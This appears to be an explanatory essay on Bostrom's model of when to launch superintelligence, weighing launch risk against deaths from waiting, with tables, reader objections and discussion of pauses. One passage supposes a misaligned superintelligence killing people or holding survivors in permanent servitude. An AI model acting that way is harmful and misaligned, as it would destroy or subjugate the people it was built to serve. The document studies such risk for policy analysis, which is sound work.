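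| Scenario | Average pause without tests | With tests | Risk at launch without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available now, later progress 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Available now, later progress 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| Five years away, progress 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

Testing can lead to an earlier launch with a slightly higher average risk, as in the second row, because the planner stops delaying systems that keep passing. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but by less than 4%.

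The gain is small partly because the tests are weak. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass is hardly any evidence about which risk a system has.

### The cost of neglected safety work

This model assumes that the risk falls only if somebody does the safety work, so we can also use it to estimate how much starting that work late raises the risk. If the risk would have fallen by 10% a year, losing three years of progress leaves it 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times as high on any given launch date.

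Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk and developers will launch in ten years regardless. Steady safety work lowers the risk at launch to 7.0%, but if the work starts three years late, the risk is 9.6%. The late start adds 2.6 percentage points, or about 8.8 million expected deaths among 340 million Americans. This is ten times the 0.26 points that a three-year delay added in the spending example, because the initial risk is higher and safety work removes more of it.

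If the launch can move too, part of the loss takes the form of a longer wait. With a 50% initial risk, no discounting and Bostrom's own death rate, the options are:

| Safety work | Launch after | Risk at launch | Expected life-years per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on time | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 910 |
| Starts three years late, launch date unchanged | 9.4 years | 25.6% | 833 |
| Starts three years late, launch postponed | 12.4 years | 18.6% | 847 |

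Postponing the launch by three years restores the original level of safety, but about 7% of the people who would have lived to see the earlier launch die in the meantime. The postponement recovers less than a fifth of the loss from delaying safety investment. If competition between companies sets the launch date, the full effect of delaying safety investment is higher risk.

With a 20% initial risk, the same neglect causes a loss of less than one life-year per person. The planner would have waited only eight months, so launching at once is hardly worse. The loss is small mostly because the model has a high death rate. Anyone who thinks the best wait is closer to ten years must also think the neglected work was worth much more.

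### When the survival of humanity is what counts

Bostrom cites several earlier models that weigh AI risk against something other than the deaths of individuals. One of these, Binder's 2021 model, maximises the chance that humanity survives. Waiting is dangerous because something else, such as nuclear war, could destroy humanity first. According to Bostrom, the best time to launch in this model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals this background hazard.

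If λ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and safety improvement means growth in the chance of a successful launch, the rule gives p* = λ/(λ + r). With Stern's value for λ of 0.1% a year and a 10% yearly fall in the AI risk, p* is 0.9%. Starting from a 20% AI risk, the best wait is 29 years, compared with eight months when only the lifespans of existing people count. The formulas are nearly the same, but an average person is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct, so waiting seems much more dangerous from the individual's point of view.

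Jones's 2024 paper on AI weighs higher income against the risk of extinction. As Bostrom describes it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Suppose growth is 10% a year, the yearly risk is 1%, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% permanently, but the expected loss from the risk is 1% of what people would lose by dying. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

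How soon that happens depends on μ, which measures how fast extra income loses value. With μ at 1, it takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction by then is 33%. With μ at 2, it takes about 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4.4%. Bostrom adds that if AI also reduces mortality, the tolerable risk in Jones's model is far greater, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra income soon does.

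Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that economic growth can make humanity safer, and he later developed the argument with Philip Trammell. As Bostrom summarizes it, humanity is now advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they will give up more income for safety. Faster growth can therefore improve the odds of long-run survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raises the risk for a while.

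For example, a hazard of 0.2% a year for 100 years gives an 18% chance of extinction. If faster growth halves the period but raises the hazard to 0.3%, the chance is 14%. If it raises the hazard to 0.5%, the chance is 22%, and slower growth would have been safer. The argument also assumes that richer societies buy more protection and that the protection works. It applies best to dangers that build up year by year, and less well to a one-time risk at the launch of a particular system, because reaching the launch sooner leaves less time to prepare.

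### Objections to counting only people alive today

Readers who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected most to its omission of future generations. One wrote that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably died out. Others pointed out that counting life-years misses some of what living people want, such as for their children to have a future or for the world not to end.

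Bostrom replied that he does not hold this view, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

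Another reader tested how much the omission matters by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait then grows from eight months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect 1,008 years each instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6%.

This objection seems the most damaging. Near the best date to deploy, another year of delay changes life expectancy very little, while the risk of extinction keeps falling. Even modest concern for others therefore justifies a much longer wait.

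### The 97% threshold

Bostrom notes that his "risk" could also stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out that the simple model would then also favour killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% could live for slightly over 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find horrifying.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that 97% is the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that this does not make such a risk acceptable. The later models add considerations that the simple one omits. He also saw a possible moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing a technology to progress.

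The reply is partly fair, since a 3% discount rate alone cuts the threshold to 44%. But launches that most people would consider reckless are still optimal in the later models. With risk aversion, a 3% discount rate and later life twice as good, a planner who starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year launches when the risk reaches 20.6%.

### Plans that never reach the launch

Another objection is that a government that repeats the calculation every year might never launch. The reader argued that if the best wait under the model is three years today, it will be three years again next year, because the calculation will again include only the people then alive.

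In the model, a year of safety work lowers the risk, so recalculating after that year gives a shorter wait. At a 3% discount rate, a 20% risk calls for a wait of 2.6 years. A year later, the risk is 18% and the remaining wait is 1.6 years, so the planned deployment date has not changed.

Postponing deployment goes wrong if the expected safety progress never happens. A government that counts on a 10% improvement each year, funds no safety work and finds the risk still at 20% will put off the launch by another 2.6 years every time it checks. People keep dying during these delays, and the risk does not fall.

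Bostrom describes two other ways deployment could be postponed endlessly. People may dread an immediate danger much more than a distant one, and so delay again whenever the planned date arrives. Or each new group of people in charge may be neither old nor ill, and so have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body.

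### Who gets the longer lives

Several readers thought the 1,400-year lifespan arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it mainly to illustrate the point. With discounting, it matters little whether lives after a launch last 1,400 years or a billion. At a 3% discount rate, with later life twice as good, even an unlimited lifespan shortens the wait by about a month when the initial risk is 50%.

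The case for launching early depends heavily on how much AI would extend life. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, launching immediately would be better than never launching only if the risk were below 33%. With a starting risk of 20%, no discounting and 10% safety progress, the best wait would be almost 11 years, compared with eight months under the larger gain.

The same applies if only some people benefit. Bostrom's model gives the longer life to everyone, so it doesn't cover the case one reader raised, in which only billionaires receive the treatments. If a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the best wait would be about 2.8 years.

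The outcome of a failed launch is also uncertain. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. One reader countered that some survivors might live in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely one is. A reader called this a glaring omission in an analysis based on the deaths that waiting causes.

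### What a real pause might do

Bostrom stresses that nobody can simply set the launch date. A pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It could push the work into secret or military programmes, let computing hardware and algorithms build up until progress resumes in a sudden jump, or become permanent. A commenter replied that many of these objections describe failed pauses and do not show that a well-enforced pause would be harmful.

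The risk of a permanent ban can matter a lot when the gain from waiting is small. With a 20% initial risk, 10% safety progress, a 3% discount rate and equally good later life, the best pause raises the expected value of people's lives by only 1.2%, and a 4% chance of the pause becoming permanent would cancel that gain. With a 50% initial risk, even a permanent ban would be better than launching immediately. These figures again use Bostrom's high death rate and count only existing people, so they probably understate the value of pausing.

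Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who initiates them. The leading developer could use some of its lead to take additional precautions. This requires no new regulator, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to continue after it has stopped being useful. An international agreement could stop the work from moving elsewhere, but only if it is enforced, and enforcement has its own dangers.

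Some AI developers paused parts of their work in 2026 on safety grounds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for "an extra year or two". Both the developers and Amodei gave a length of delay, which Bostrom's model is meant to calculate from the initial risk and the speed of safety progress.

Running the formula backwards shows that people who want to wait one to two years could hold quite different views of the danger. With a 3% discount rate and equally good later life, that wait is best if the initial risk is about 17% to 19% and falls by 10% a year, or if it is about 6.5% to 13% and halves every year. With the current death rate of 0.76% instead of 2.5%, the ranges are 5% to 6% and 2% to 4%, respectively.

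One company probably could not manage a delay of a year or more alone. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so its competitors would have to wait as well.
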